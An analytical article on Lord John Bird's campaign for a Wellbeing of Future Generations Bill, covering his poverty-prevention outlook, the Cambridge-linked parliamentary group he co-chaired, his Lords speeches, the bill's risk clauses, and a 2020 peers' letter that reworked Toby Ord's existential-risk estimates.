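# Lord John Bird on future generations, catastrophic risk and technology

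## Lord Bird and the parliamentary group for future generations

Lord John Bird is a British publisher and anti-poverty campaigner who co-founded The Big Issue, a magazine that homeless people sell on the street. In 2015 he entered the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, as a crossbencher, a member who belongs to no party. Since 2019 he has campaigned for a law that would require the government to weigh the interests of people not yet born.

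Lord Bird came to the subject through homelessness, but University of Cambridge researchers who study how humanity might end advised him on his bill, and he co-chaired a parliamentary group that their centre had helped to found. Some documents with his name on them therefore use the vocabulary of human extinction, and it is not always easy to tell how much of it is his own.

### From relief to prevention

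Bird described that route in a 2022 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Lord Bird on the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*. He grew up in the slums of Notting Hill in London, was homeless at five, went into an orphanage, and later served time for shoplifting and housebreaking. He said that one of the institutions that held him cost three times as much as a place at Eton. Much of his politics follows from the state having spent heavily on him after things had gone wrong and very little beforehand.

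On The Big Issue's tenth anniversary, in September 2001, *The Times* asked Bird what he would do next. He said he had spent ten years "fixing clocks" and would spend the next ten or twenty "preventing the clocks breaking". This led to a scheme he calls PECC, which sorts social work by when it reaches people and stands for prevention, emergency, coping and cure. Prevention acts on the causes of a harm before it appears. Emergency work responds to a crisis, coping sustains people who stay in need, and cure gets them out of it. Money that stops an eviction would count as prevention, while a bed for the night would count as emergency work.

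Bird estimated that about 80% of the people and bodies that intervene in social problems, including governments, charities and wealthy donors, work in emergency and coping. He gave no data for the figure and said in the same interview that he relies on hunches and is not a researcher, so it is best read as a campaigner's rough impression. He argued that the imbalance arises because the people who intervene mostly live in comfort and have never received such help themselves, so they give when a crisis becomes visible to them. He also denied that the British state is incapable of thinking ahead. The Treasury plans airports and railways decades in advance, he said, but will not invest in the same way in the 35% of children whom, by his figures, schools fail.

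Bird decided in 2012 to seek a seat in Parliament. He applied to be a "people's peer", a route open to the public through interviews, and won a place at the end of 2015. Other members immediately began bringing him emergencies, such as people sleeping in the underground. He told them, "I'm here to get rid of poverty", and that he had come only for prevention. One of his early bills was meant to let tenants' record of paying rent count towards their credit rating. It failed, though he thinks it changed some practice. He then heard about a 2015 Welsh law on the wellbeing of future generations, met Sophie Howe, the commissioner who oversaw it, and took up the idea for the whole UK.

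### Existential risk, catastrophic risk and short-termism

The Cambridge researchers had instead started with existential and catastrophic risks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of potential from which humanity could never recover. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large, typically global, harm from which humanity might still recover.

The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, an official account of its researchers' influence on policy, uses the Black Death to distinguish two kinds of disaster: another plague that deadly would be terrible for the people who lived through it, while a disaster that derailed civilisation would also harm later generations. Medieval Europe lost a large part of its population and recovered. *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, the charity evaluator Founders Pledge's recommendation of the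 group that Bird co-chaired, gives the contrasting example of a "civilization-ending plague", which would also prevent later generations from existing.

This distinction is important for interpreting Bird. Anyone who dislikes paying for avoidable disasters has reason to want better pandemic planning, but treating existential risk as a special category also requires accepting that the loss of all later generations matters greatly in itself.

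Bird and the researchers share more ground on short-termism, which means giving too little weight to effects that fall after the next election or budget. Bambos Charalambous, a Labour MP who chaired the group alongside Bird, wrote in PoliticsHome's *We must look to the long-term* that ministers have an incentive to make changes that people will notice within the few years before the next election or reshuffle. Bird's complaint about emergency spending is much the same, though it starts from homelessness.

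### The group before Bird

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal group of MPs and peers who meet to discuss a topic. Parliament recognises these groups but gives them no powers or money, so charities or companies often pay for the staff of the busier ones.

The All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations grew out of a student project. Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, of a Cambridge student society, compared how different countries represent people not yet born, and recommended an APPG for the UK as "a good first step" towards cross-party support. Cambridge students set it up in October 2017 with help from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the university. CSER said in its announcement that the group would allow more productive discussion about future generations, "and hence existential risk". The first officers,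 who did not include Bird, were the MPs Daniel Zeichner (chair), Charalambous and Cheryl Gillan, and Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of CSER.

The public launch followed in Parliament on 22 January 2018. Angus Hanton described it in *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations*, an eyewitness report for a charity concerned with fairness between generations. He recorded that Rees named the technological risks as biological, cyber and from artificial intelligence. He also noted that no speaker compared the neglect of the unborn with the way older people had treated younger ones over housing, pensions and public debt. Hanton guessed that the organisers wanted to keep attention on future generations rather than living ones. Bird's usual example, the child who leaves school unable to read, concerns the living generations that the launch left out.

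In 2018 the group ran a series of events on managing technological risk. One, on 19 July, was about how to make AI safe for humans. According to CSER, the speakers disagreed about the main risk. Edward Felten, a computer scientist who had advised the Obama White House, expected AI to stay narrow and thought policymakers should worry about people using machines against one another. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, saw a very real chance of a superior general AI within a few decades and called the risk of failing to control it potentially existential. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath spoke about inequality and the changing nature of work. Shahar Avin of CSER discussed what governments could regulate and thought computing hardware would be far easier than algorithms. Rees chaired. CSER planned further events that year on biotechnology, environmental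 resources and nuclear risks, and the series came to five. Bird held no office in the group at the time of the AI event, and the event is not evidence of his views.

### Co-chair from February 2019

Bird became co-chair of the APPG for Future Generations in February 2019, according to the University of Cambridge, and visited CSER on 1 March to discuss the launch of his campaign and the bill. The group's first impact report is consistent with that date, listing him as co-chair in March 2019, when the group had 23 members and few parliamentarians came to its events.

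The university goes further, reporting that Bird "confirmed" his campaign would not have started without CSER's work. It made that claim in a submission to a national assessment of research, which rewards universities for influence outside academia, and it paraphrased his testimonial without quoting it. In the 2022 interview, Bird traced the idea to Wales. Both accounts can be true, since a Welsh law may have provided the model and Cambridge may have helped him turn it into a Westminster campaign. But according to the APPG's own report, Bird already had plans for a bill in March 2019, just as the group's first paid staff were starting work, so it is hard to believe that the group gave him the cause.

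Those staff came largely from the field of existential risk. Sam Hilton, a former civil servant, had founded the London branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources and has put a lot of money into work on existential risk. Caroline Baylon had worked on cybersecurity and foresight. Both were research affiliates at CSER, according to the APPG for Future Generations' *About the Secretariat*.

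The group had 108 members in June 2021, up from 80 a year earlier, according to *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021). They included 38 Labour members, 29 Conservatives and 19 crossbenchers. Running the group for the 13 months to the end of that June cost £63,500, which paid for roughly 1.7 full-time staff. The money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, through which effective altruists had supported the group, and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $250,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*.

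According to both its impact reports, the secretariat's mission was to help parliamentarians ensure that the government respects the rights of future generations and "is effectively addressing existential and catastrophic risks". The APPG for Future Generations' *Future Generations Strategy 2020-21* (2020), its planning document for the same period, lists existential risk as one of three examples of what the group might work on and calls it "not our sole focus". But it also describes a cultural shift towards long-term thinking as "a stepping stone to a focus on existential risk". The staff set a horizon of 200 years or more and distinguished their niche from work on today's young people, education and current inequalities between generations, which are the subjects Bird talks about most.

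According to the strategy, a significant part of the funding came from groups particularly interested in existential risk, and the staff had to bear this in mind. The secretariat's public page says that the parliamentary members and the staff set the agenda and then looked for funders who liked it. Both accounts are probably accurate, and neither describes Bird choosing the group's work on extreme risks.

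### Who did the work

With Baylon's help, Hilton wrote a paper on how the UK manages risk, what it could learn from COVID-19 and whether it was ready for the next disaster. They worked on it as CSER affiliates, with extra money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The group launched the paper in February 2021, with forewords by Graham Stuart, a Conservative MP, and Charalambous. The next month the government promised to review its approach to risk assessment. Hilton also wrote a paper with Sahil Shah, a food security specialist, which came out that June. The group's list of its publications, *Our research*, does not credit Bird with any of them. Lord Rees led the successful request for a special House of Lords committee on risk assessment, supported by 16 other members of the group.

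Brian and Hilton say that Bird and his team at The Big Issue primarily led the campaign for his bill. But the secretariat put about a quarter of its time into the campaign, twice what it gave to the risk paper, and helped redraft the bill.

Bird co-chaired for years a group that said openly that it worked on existential risk, and he must have found its staff useful and its aims respectable. His co-chairmanship is some evidence of sympathy with that work, but weak evidence about his priorities, because the group recruited on a much broader appeal than extinction. A peer could join out of concern for the climate or for children in poverty. Under their strategy, the staff learned what members cared about and looked for openings that matched. A co-chair could therefore get expert help with a bill without accepting that extinction matters more than poverty, or holding any view about how likely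 extinction is.

The group's choice of topics is also a poor guide to what its officers thought, because its work depended heavily on its secretary. In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, Hilton, who posts as weeatquince (2025), recalled that the sessions followed members' interests but also matched Hilton's own interests in long-term decision-making, national risk management and pandemic preparedness. When Baylon took over in 2022, the work moved towards defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. Baylon had to stop in early 2024 because of a family emergency, and the group lost its registration that March. It returned in November 2025 with new officers.

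The staff also drafted material for members. Brian and Hilton report drafting remarks for Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat MP, for a Commons debate in May 2021 in which she spoke about nuclear proliferation, future technologies and future pandemics. They also list opinion articles "for Simon Fell MP and Lord Bird" in the *Evening Standard*, *The Telegraph*, *The House* magazine and PoliticsHome. The secretariat may therefore have written the phrases about risk in articles Bird signed in those years, so readers can treat them as his own only if something he said elsewhere supports them.

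## What Bird told the House of Lords

Bird's speeches in the Lords are better evidence of his own priorities than articles that the group's staff may have drafted. He digresses, tells jokes and draws on his own life, and in March 2020 he told the House he was turning to his notes only when he reached the list of what the bill asked for. He made five substantive contributions on future generations between June 2019 and February 2022. He talked mostly about poverty and did not mention artificial intelligence or human extinction in any of them.

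### From June 2019 to February 2022

On 20 June 2019 Bird opened a general debate on representing future generations in policy. According to the transcript (House of Lords, 2019), he began with homelessness, explained his PECC scheme and said he had come to Parliament to dismantle poverty. He also complained about the closure of libraries and the loss of bookshops. He expected people to ask why a campaigner for the homeless was now talking about climate change, and answered that the streets would keep filling up unless government dealt with tomorrow as well as today. He came closest in the chamber to saying how his route differed from that of the Cambridge researchers in his closing speech, when he said he had arrived at future generations from poverty, "as opposed to considering other wider issues".

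Six days later Bird asked how the government made public bodies meet present needs without damaging later generations' ability to meet theirs. The House of Lords' *Future Generations Debate* (2019) records the exchange. Lord Young of Cookham, answering for the government, pointed to falling public debt and to the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on judging spending proposals. Bird mentioned the climate demonstration outside Parliament that day and said the country was moving towards "many big problems", of which he named only poverty and education. He also asked for a meeting about the Welsh law.

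His bill had its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, on 13 March 2020, two days after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. The House of Lords' *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020) contains the whole debate. Bird spoke about destitute people at Westminster station, the mentally ill, social housing, austerity and the difficulty of securing convictions for rape. He mentioned the coronavirus only in his closing speech, where he said it was "interesting" to be debating the bill in the middle of the outbreak. Lord Crisp, another crossbencher, linked the virus to the bill's purpose, saying that waiting for a virus to arrive was a good time to think about the long term and "the frailty of the way we do things".

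A new version of the bill reached second reading on 25 June 2021. The House of Lords' *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Debate* (2021) prints Bird's words but omits most of the other speakers. He spoke about tuition fees, mental illness, the closure of mines and steelworks, biodiversity, evictions and violence against children. He did not mention COVID-19, though his audience wore face masks. His only remark about technology was that digital life separated children, including his own, from each other. At the third reading, on 4 February 2022, he thanked his supporters and repeated that he had come to the Lords to prevent poverty. He named no other danger. The bill then went to the Commons.

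| Occasion | Pandemics | Climate | Technology | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, 20 June 2019 | No | In passing | No | No |
| Question, 26 June 2019 | No | Only by mentioning the demonstration | No | No |
| Second reading, 13 March 2020 | Coronavirus, in closing | Environmental damage in general terms | No | No |
| Second reading, 25 June 2021 | No | Biodiversity and environmental damage | Children's "digital separation" | No |
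| Third reading, 4 February 2022 | No | No | No | No |

### The argument from unintended consequences

Bird made his fullest argument for the bill in March 2020. He said that governments take decisions to solve present problems, usually with good intentions, but nobody has the job of asking what those decisions will do in twenty or forty years. The harm then appears somewhere else, and later governments spend time and money repairing it. In his view, a commissioner for future generations would raise the alarm at the start, when avoiding the harm is still cheap.

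Bird's main example was the closure of the large mental asylums in the 1980s. Ministers promised "care in the community" instead, but Bird said little of it was provided, and patients ended up on the streets, in prisons and in accident and emergency departments. He said that he and others had predicted this at the time. If he is right, the consequence was unintended but foreseeable, and the problem was that ministers didn't have to listen to anyone who foresaw it. That supports the case for a commissioner with real powers much more than for one who only publishes forecasts.

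The Rent Act 1965 fits his description better. Parliament passed it to protect tenants after the scandal of Peter Rachman, a landlord who drove people out of their homes in the part of London where Bird was born. The Act let tenants dispute their rent before a tribunal. Bird said landlords responded by selling up, so poorer tenants turned to social housing. Councils then had to reserve their homes for the most desperate, and estates that had once housed police officers and trainee teachers alongside the unemployed lost their social mix. His explanation is plausible, but he offered no evidence of how much the Act contributed, and private renting in Britain had been shrinking for decades before 1965.

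Bird's third case was the austerity of the coalition government that took office in 2010. He cited Lord Tugendhat, a Conservative, who had said the day before that the damage from the cuts would go on and on. In 2021 he added university tuition fees, which he said had frightened off young people whose parents had no savings. He joked that the bill could be called the "Hindsight Bill", and asked why there was no Minister for Hindsight.

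Some of his supporters thought he had picked poor examples. In the 2021 debate, which the House of Lords' *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021) reports in full, Lady Watkins said that closing the asylums had been right but that failing to provide suitable accommodation had been wrong. Lord Young of Norwood Green, a Labour peer, called the asylums appalling and pointed out that a Labour government had introduced tuition fees, after which the number of working-class students had risen. Bird replied that he would never defend the asylums, which he had seen while visiting relatives, but that it was indefensible to close something without replacing it. He did not answer the point about fees.

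The amount of damage is also uncertain. In 2019 Bird said that about 70% of Parliament's effort went on poverty. In 2020 he gave the same figure for local authorities, and suggested that a bank might work out how much of Parliament's time went on repairing old laws. By 2021 he was applying the figure to Parliament again, but now it covered lost biodiversity and closed industries as well as poverty. The 70% seems to be a way of saying "most", and is not a sound basis for a cost estimate.

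### Dangers without precedent

Bird's argument from past mistakes applies only partly to advanced AI or to pandemics worse than any on record, because his evidence always comes from decisions whose results he has since seen. Lord Giddens, a sociologist and Labour peer, explained in the 2019 debate that the accumulated knowledge of the past is of little use against many global risks because they are too new. The problem is worse for extinction, since nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

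Part of the argument still holds. If governments neglect slow and distant harms because present problems take up their attention, they will probably neglect unfamiliar dangers too, and it makes sense to give somebody the job of watching for them. But nearly all of Bird's examples are things governments did. A commissioner who checked new laws for side effects might have caught the flaws in the care in the community policy, but would have no new law to check if the danger came from a virus or a company's laboratory. To catch dangers like these, the commissioner would need to look for threats as well as examine policies. Bird's bill provided for a report on future risks, but he hardly used that part of it in his speeches.

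Lord Rees made an argument that depends much less on precedent. In 2019 he said it was worth paying an insurance premium now to protect children who would live beyond 2100 from the worst climate scenarios. In 2020 he extended this argument to global threats that might emerge a century ahead. People insure houses that have never burned down because a small certain cost can be worth paying to avoid a large uncertain loss. If a disaster would cost £2 trillion and has a one in a thousand chance of happening in a given year, the expected loss is £2 billion a year. A measure that removed the risk for less than that would pay for itself.

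Rees complained that governments discount later benefits so steeply that their investment decisions give almost no weight to anything after about 2050. At a constant 3.5% a year, the Treasury rate that the Labour peer Lord Whitty quoted in 2020, preventing £1,000 of harm in a hundred years' time is worth only about £32 today. The argument also requires an estimate of probability, and Giddens told the House that the path of AI was very hard to calculate. Still, somebody worried about existential risk would need this form of argument, and Bird did not use it in any of these debates.

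Bird also did not use the vocabulary of Lord Howarth of Newport, a Labour peer who supported the bill's aims. Howarth spoke in March 2020 of "looming existential risks" and listed artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, biological warfare and pandemics "natural or engineered". He cited *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, for the idea that today's existential risks are man-made, and concluded that better policy could in principle save humanity from itself. But his list also included austerity, child poverty and debt, which are not existential risks in the strict sense. He seems to have used the phrase for anything very grave. Lady Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat, likewise spoke of "the survival of humankind" that afternoon, in a speech mostly about children's health.

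The Bishop of Oxford sat on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. In June 2019 he had named algorithmic decision-making and facial recognition among the areas where future generations would need a voice. Both are common uses of AI, though he did not use the term. His worries about young people's mental health and companies exploiting the vulnerable were much closer to Bird's concerns than to Howarth's.

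### Objections and replies

Bird's critics mostly agreed that government should think further ahead, but objected to how he proposed to make it do so. In 2019 Lord Bethell, a Conservative, distrusted anyone who claimed to speak for people without a vote, and said that a commission for future generations made him think of autocrats. Bird replied with the example of the Great Stink of 1858 (he gave the year as 1885), when the smell of sewage in the Thames led to the building of London's main sewers. He said local authorities and businesses had resisted paying for drainage until a commissioner stepped in. The story may show that an official can break a deadlock, but it is a poor example of prevention, since Parliament acted only after the stench had become unbearable.

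Lord True, the Cabinet Office minister, answered for the government at both second readings. In 2020 he said the government had reservations about creating a new public body and new duties. He was also wary of how much the bill relied on one commissioner and of the court action it could allow. He argued that ministers were already looking ahead through the target of net zero emissions by 2050 and a planned review of the Green Book. Bird said he had not expected True to "roll over". He offered the bill as a menu from which the government might not take everything, and thanked Lord Aberdare, who had urged him to simplify it and go more gently.

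True raised sharper objections in 2021. He argued that a commission with legal powers, whose members served for seven years, might entrench one view of the future when Parliament existed to argue over different views. It might even relieve departments of the thinking they ought to do themselves. Bird replied that ministers nearly always told him they took the future into account, and that he did not believe them. He said that 800,000 people were facing eviction and 200,000 children were sleeping on other people's sofas. If right, these figures are a good reason to doubt that existing arrangements work, but they do not address True's point that a commission could make departments lazier.

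Lord Mackay of Clashfern supported the bill but could not see how anyone could plan for the unexpected. Lord Flight, who opposed it, said that nobody had forecast COVID-19 and that the biggest events would always come as a surprise. Bird did not reply to either. Lord Bourne of Aberystwyth, a Conservative, gave the best answer. He reminded the House that the government had held a pandemic flu exercise in October 2016. He said it had shown that the country had too few ventilators, and that nobody had acted on the finding. Officials did not know which virus would come or when, but they knew enough to prepare. The exercise was an ideal example for Bird's bill, and using it would have led him directly to catastrophic risk.

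Lord Moylan, a Conservative, called the bill "avowedly anti-democratic" because it assumed that voters could not be trusted with the future. He added that markets already plan for later generations, since the Victorian investors who built the railways needed them to run for a century. Bird joked about the first charge and never really answered it. On the second, he wrongly said that the government had to rescue and nationalise the railways in 1936; they were nationalised in 1948. His stronger point was that markets were not preventing biodiversity loss or stopping 37% of children from failing at school.

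Lord Lilley, another Conservative, raised a deeper objection. He argued that climate policy makes poor people today pay to benefit descendants who will be far richer than they are. A campaigner against poverty should take that seriously. People who worry about existential risk usually reply that his argument assumes the descendants will exist and prosper, which extinction or a permanent collapse would prevent. Bird responded only to Lilley's passing quotation from Lenin, with another Lenin quotation.

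### Artificial intelligence

Bird asked about AI on 5 December 2023, during an exchange about its use in the Department for Work and Pensions. The House of Lords' *Department for Work and Pensions* (2023) records him asking whether AI would get people a better deal and help them off social security, so that the country could use the abilities of millions "caught in the Bastille of poverty". He focused on the poor, as he did when discussing future generations, and asked nothing about the dangers of AI.

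Bird does not appear in the records of the larger debates on AI, though some of those records are incomplete. The House of Lords' summary of the debate of 24 July 2023, *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), lists only seven of the speakers, and Bird is not among them.

On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate on keeping advanced AI under control and asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat. The full transcript from the House of Lords (2026) shows that thirteen peers spoke and Bird was not among them. Lady Bennett and Lady Ritchie, who had both backed his bill in 2021, did speak, and Lady Browning said she was worried for future generations. The debate lasted 52 minutes and most peers miss most debates, so his not speaking shows only that he did not treat the debate as part of his campaign.

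Three weeks later, on 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Bird was not one of the first six speakers in the transcript (House of Lords, 2026), and it is unclear whether he spoke later. It is also unclear whether he took part in the debate on AI's effects on human relationships and society, which the Archbishop of Canterbury opened on 5 June 2026 (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

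## The bills and letters that carry his name

Bird hardly mentioned catastrophic risk in the Lords, but he put his name to documents that deal with it directly. The notes to his 2021 bill give "existential risk" as the reason for one of its main provisions, and a letter he signed in March 2020 put the chance of humanity not surviving the century at one in six. Other people contributed to several of these documents.

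### Four versions of the bill

Bird introduced the Future Generations Bill four times. It was a private member's bill, which an individual MP or peer brings without the government. Such bills usually lapse if they have not become law by the end of the parliamentary session. The first version, UK Parliament's *Well-being of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2019), dates from 21 October 2019. Parliament was dissolved for a general election about two weeks later, before peers could debate it.

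He introduced another version of the bill on 8 January 2020. It had its second reading in March but never reached committee, where peers go through a bill line by line. The government replied that it could not support the bill "as it stands", which Brian and Hilton took to mean that an amended one might do better.

Bird introduced the redrafted bill on 20 May 2021. It had come first in the Lords ballot for private members' bills, which gave it priority, and it is the only version that passed that House. UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022) shows that the bill reached the Commons on 8 February 2022, where the Conservative MP Simon Fell sponsored it, and got no further than first reading. The fourth version, of 8 July 2022, never had a second reading in the Lords, according to UK Parliament.

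The law firm DLA Piper (2021) described the third version of Bird's bill as mostly identical to the Welsh Act. The Welsh Act already required ministers to publish a report on future trends after each election. Bird's bill added an assessment of risks and each department's plans for dealing with them.

The redraft also dropped a duty on companies to consider how their activities affect the country's wellbeing, which appears in the official summary of the second version in UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020). The 2021 version covers a private company only when it carries out public functions. The APPG's staff wanted the redraft to appeal to a largely Conservative Parliament, and dropping the duty probably helped. But that duty was the provision most likely to have applied to a company developing dangerous technology.

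### What the bill would require

UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]*, which Bird introduced in May 2021, defines the future generations principle in clause 3. A public body follows the principle if it seeks to meet present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". The wording comes from the UN's 1987 definition of sustainable development and fits extinction poorly. It protects the needs of later generations without requiring that any exist, and on a strict reading, people who never exist have no unmet needs. A court would probably still find that a policy likely to destroy humanity breached the principle.

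Each public body must set wellbeing objectives, and clause 7 requires it to take account of the need to "forecast and manage emerging risks" that could undermine them. Under clause 11, a body that proposes a change in spending, tax or policy must publish an impact assessment looking at least 25 years ahead, or explain why it does not need one. If the assessment finds harm to the body's objectives, the body must publish how it intends to reduce that harm. Changes for defence or national security need no assessment. A danger that did not start with a public body's own proposal, such as a new virus, would not require one either.

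Clause 16 partly fills that gap. Within a year of each general election, a minister must publish a "futures and forecasting report" covering at least the next 25 years. The report must assess global risks, "high-impact, low-probability risks" and risks that may emerge or grow, and explain its method. It must also contain each department's plans to prevent and manage these risks and prepare for the consequences. The minister must take account of UN goals, three expert bodies on climate and biodiversity, and the views of people aged 11 to 25. The clause lists no equivalent body on infectious disease or technology.

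The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which independently checks the government's finances, would use the report to advise the Treasury on risks facing later generations. It would also estimate the likelihood of "total economic collapse". This is the closest the bill's main provisions come to mentioning catastrophe, and they do not mention extinction, existential risk, pandemics or AI.

The notes published with the bill are more explicit. Bird (2021), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes*, said the risk report was meant to improve the country's "preparedness for existential risk", and complained that the government's National Risk Register looked only two years ahead. He hoped the bill would help with poverty, climate change and pandemics, and used a future pandemic as an example of the uncertainty the OBR should weigh. The commentary on the risk clauses does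 not mention AI. Such notes have no legal force, and they conventionally name the bill's sponsor as their author, so Bird's name does not prove that he wrote them.

### A pandemic and AI under the bill

If the bill had been law at the general election of 4 July 2024, the new government would have had to publish its report by early July 2025 and look ahead to at least 2050. A pandemic plainly counts as a high-impact risk. The assessment would have had to cover natural outbreaks and, because it must include risks that may grow, engineered viruses. The health department might have set out plans for vaccines and hospital capacity, and the education department plans for teaching during school closures. The OBR would have advised the Treasury on the financial risk. Every department would then have had to review its wellbeing objectives, and a new Future Generations Commission would have reported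 on what public bodies should improve.

None of this would oblige anyone to buy the ventilators that the 2016 flu exercise showed were missing. Clause 17 of the bill does put some pressure on spending by making each public body publish the share of its budget that goes on prevention and explain why if the share has not risen. But a health department could raise its share by spending more on preventing obesity and still leave the country unprepared for a pandemic.

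For AI, the bill leaves even more to the minister. It does not name AI or set a test for which risks to include, so a government could include or leave out the risk of losing control of advanced AI, depending on how seriously it took the idea. Even a thorough report would contain only departments' plans, perhaps for safety testing or for talks with other countries. A company training a dangerous model would have no new duties unless it was carrying out a public function. The minister could also withhold material on national security grounds, which might cover much of what officials know about engineered viruses or military AI.

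Under the bill, people could sue a public body that failed in its wellbeing duties or ignored the commission's recommendations without good reason. They could not sue over the risk report, so it would mostly be up to Parliament to object if the report understated the risks.

### Who wrote the risk clause, and whether it would work

Bird started the campaign for the bill, and the APPG agreed to support it at an annual meeting, as its chair wrote for PoliticsHome. According to Brian and Hilton, the group's staff contributed significantly to the redraft's direction and strategy. Replying to critics on an effective altruist forum in 2022, Hilton wrote that Bird's campaign staff had done most of the drafting, using the Welsh law as a template and adding ideas from other bills. Hilton's own biggest contribution was the section on risks. CSER staff had advised writing "global risks" instead of "existential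 risks", and Hilton believed they wanted to keep the "existential" label out of the bill.

The missing words are therefore not a sign that the drafters forgot extinction. But the clause that covers it came from Hilton, a CSER affiliate, and Bird's acceptance of it is only modest evidence of his own view. The duty to report on preventative spending, which had been in the bill since 2019, looks much more like his work, because its categories run from prevention to "acute spending" and closely resemble his PECC scheme.

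Larks and John Myers criticised the bill in *Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2022). They supported its aims but thought that passing it could damage both present and future welfare. They wanted the law to name existential risks explicitly because policymakers had long neglected them. They thought the risk report could be useful, but pointed out that the government's existing published risk assessments had proved inadequate for COVID-19, which should have fallen well within their two-year horizon. They argued that a longer horizon would not help if the people assessing the risks still faced short-term political pressure. They preferred a proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, for a chief risk officer and an office for risk management.

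Larks and Myers also feared that the bill could make emergencies worse, because extra duties and assessments might delay urgent purchases in a new pandemic. They warned that judges might read "without compromising" as an absolute test. A policy with large benefits today would then be unlawful if it did even slight harm to later generations.

Hilton agreed with some of this. Hilton would have removed the courts from the bill, and had written the think tank's proposal for a chief risk officer. But Hilton thought the danger to purchasing was very small, because a public body could skip an impact assessment if it published its reasons. Hilton's main defence was that the bill was a campaigning tool and would never become law in that form. Bird's team had put in as many ideas as possible because politicians like to support a bill that contains their own. Haydn Belfield of CSER added that the bill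 mostly set out procedures to nudge politicians to think ahead, and left the choice of policies to them. Myers replied that harmful provisions in a failed bill could still reappear in a later one.

Larks and Myers were right about the risk report, since the government's failure over COVID-19 had little to do with how far ahead it looked. Their worry about emergency purchases is weaker because a public body could easily skip an assessment, though the threat of court action might still make officials cautious. Hilton's defence makes the bill weaker evidence of Bird's opinions. If his team filled it with ideas to win support, its contents mainly show what they expected other politicians to like.

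### The letter to the *Financial Times*

In March 2020, Bird and 37 other peers made a much starker claim about extinction in a letter to the *Financial Times*, which Big Issue reprinted in *Read Lord John Bird's FT letter calling for us to consider future*. They were responding to two articles in the newspaper's 21 March issue, one by the historian Yuval Harari and one by Toby Ord. Two weeks earlier, Ord (2020) had also written about existential risk for *The Guardian*, in *Why we need worst-case thinking to prevent pandemics*.

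The peers urged readers not to lose sight of the climate emergency, "unchecked technological change" and future pandemics. Citing Ord, they put the combined chance that human life "won't see the century out" at one in six. They presented Bird's bill as the country's opportunity to address such risks systematically. Lord Howarth, who had cited Ord's book at the second reading, signed the letter, but Lord Rees did not. The letter refers to Bird in the third person, so he may not have drafted it.

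The peers took the figure from Ord but changed its meaning. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years, or by about 2120. MichaelA (2020) notes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that Ord's definition includes unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction. Human life could well survive the century after such a collapse or in such a dystopia.

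Ord's total also includes dangers that the peers left out:

| Risk | Ord's estimate, next 100 years | Does the letter cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 | Only as "technological change" |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Yes |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | No |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | At most in part |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
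| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | No |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | No |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | No |
| Total | 1 in 6 | |

If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each one. For AI, both kinds of pandemic and climate change, that is 0.9 × 0.967 × 0.9999 × 0.999, or about 0.87. The dangers named in the letter therefore have a combined risk of about 13%, or one in eight. The combined risk for the whole table is about 18%, close to Ord's rounded total.

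The peers differ from Ord more in emphasis than in arithmetic. They put climate first, but Ord thought AI was a hundred times more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. They did not name AI, which makes up about 60% of his total risk. Nearly all his pandemic risk comes from engineered viruses, whereas most readers in March 2020 would have thought of natural outbreaks. The peers seem to have used his alarming number to support worries they already had.

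The peers did not pass on Ord's warning that the figures were only a guide to the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. They also did not mention MichaelA's view that even this understated the uncertainty.

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord returned to the estimates for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and said that none had moved far. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because the world was no longer on the worst path for emissions. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made extreme outcomes less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. In July 2026 he told Wiblin (2026) that AI improving itself would probably not set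 off an intelligence explosion, and that human-level general AI could easily be more than a decade away. Those views affect when the danger might come more than they affect an estimate covering a hundred years.

### Letters and articles with Simon Fell

Bird's letter to the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, was about the climate. In spring 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parts of its climate law were unconstitutional because they did not specify sufficient emissions cuts from 2031 onwards. Koessler and Araújo (2021), in *A Novel German Precedent for Protecting Future Generations*, note that young environmental activists had brought the case. The activists could expect to be alive after 2031, so the ruling did not depend on giving rights to people not yet born.

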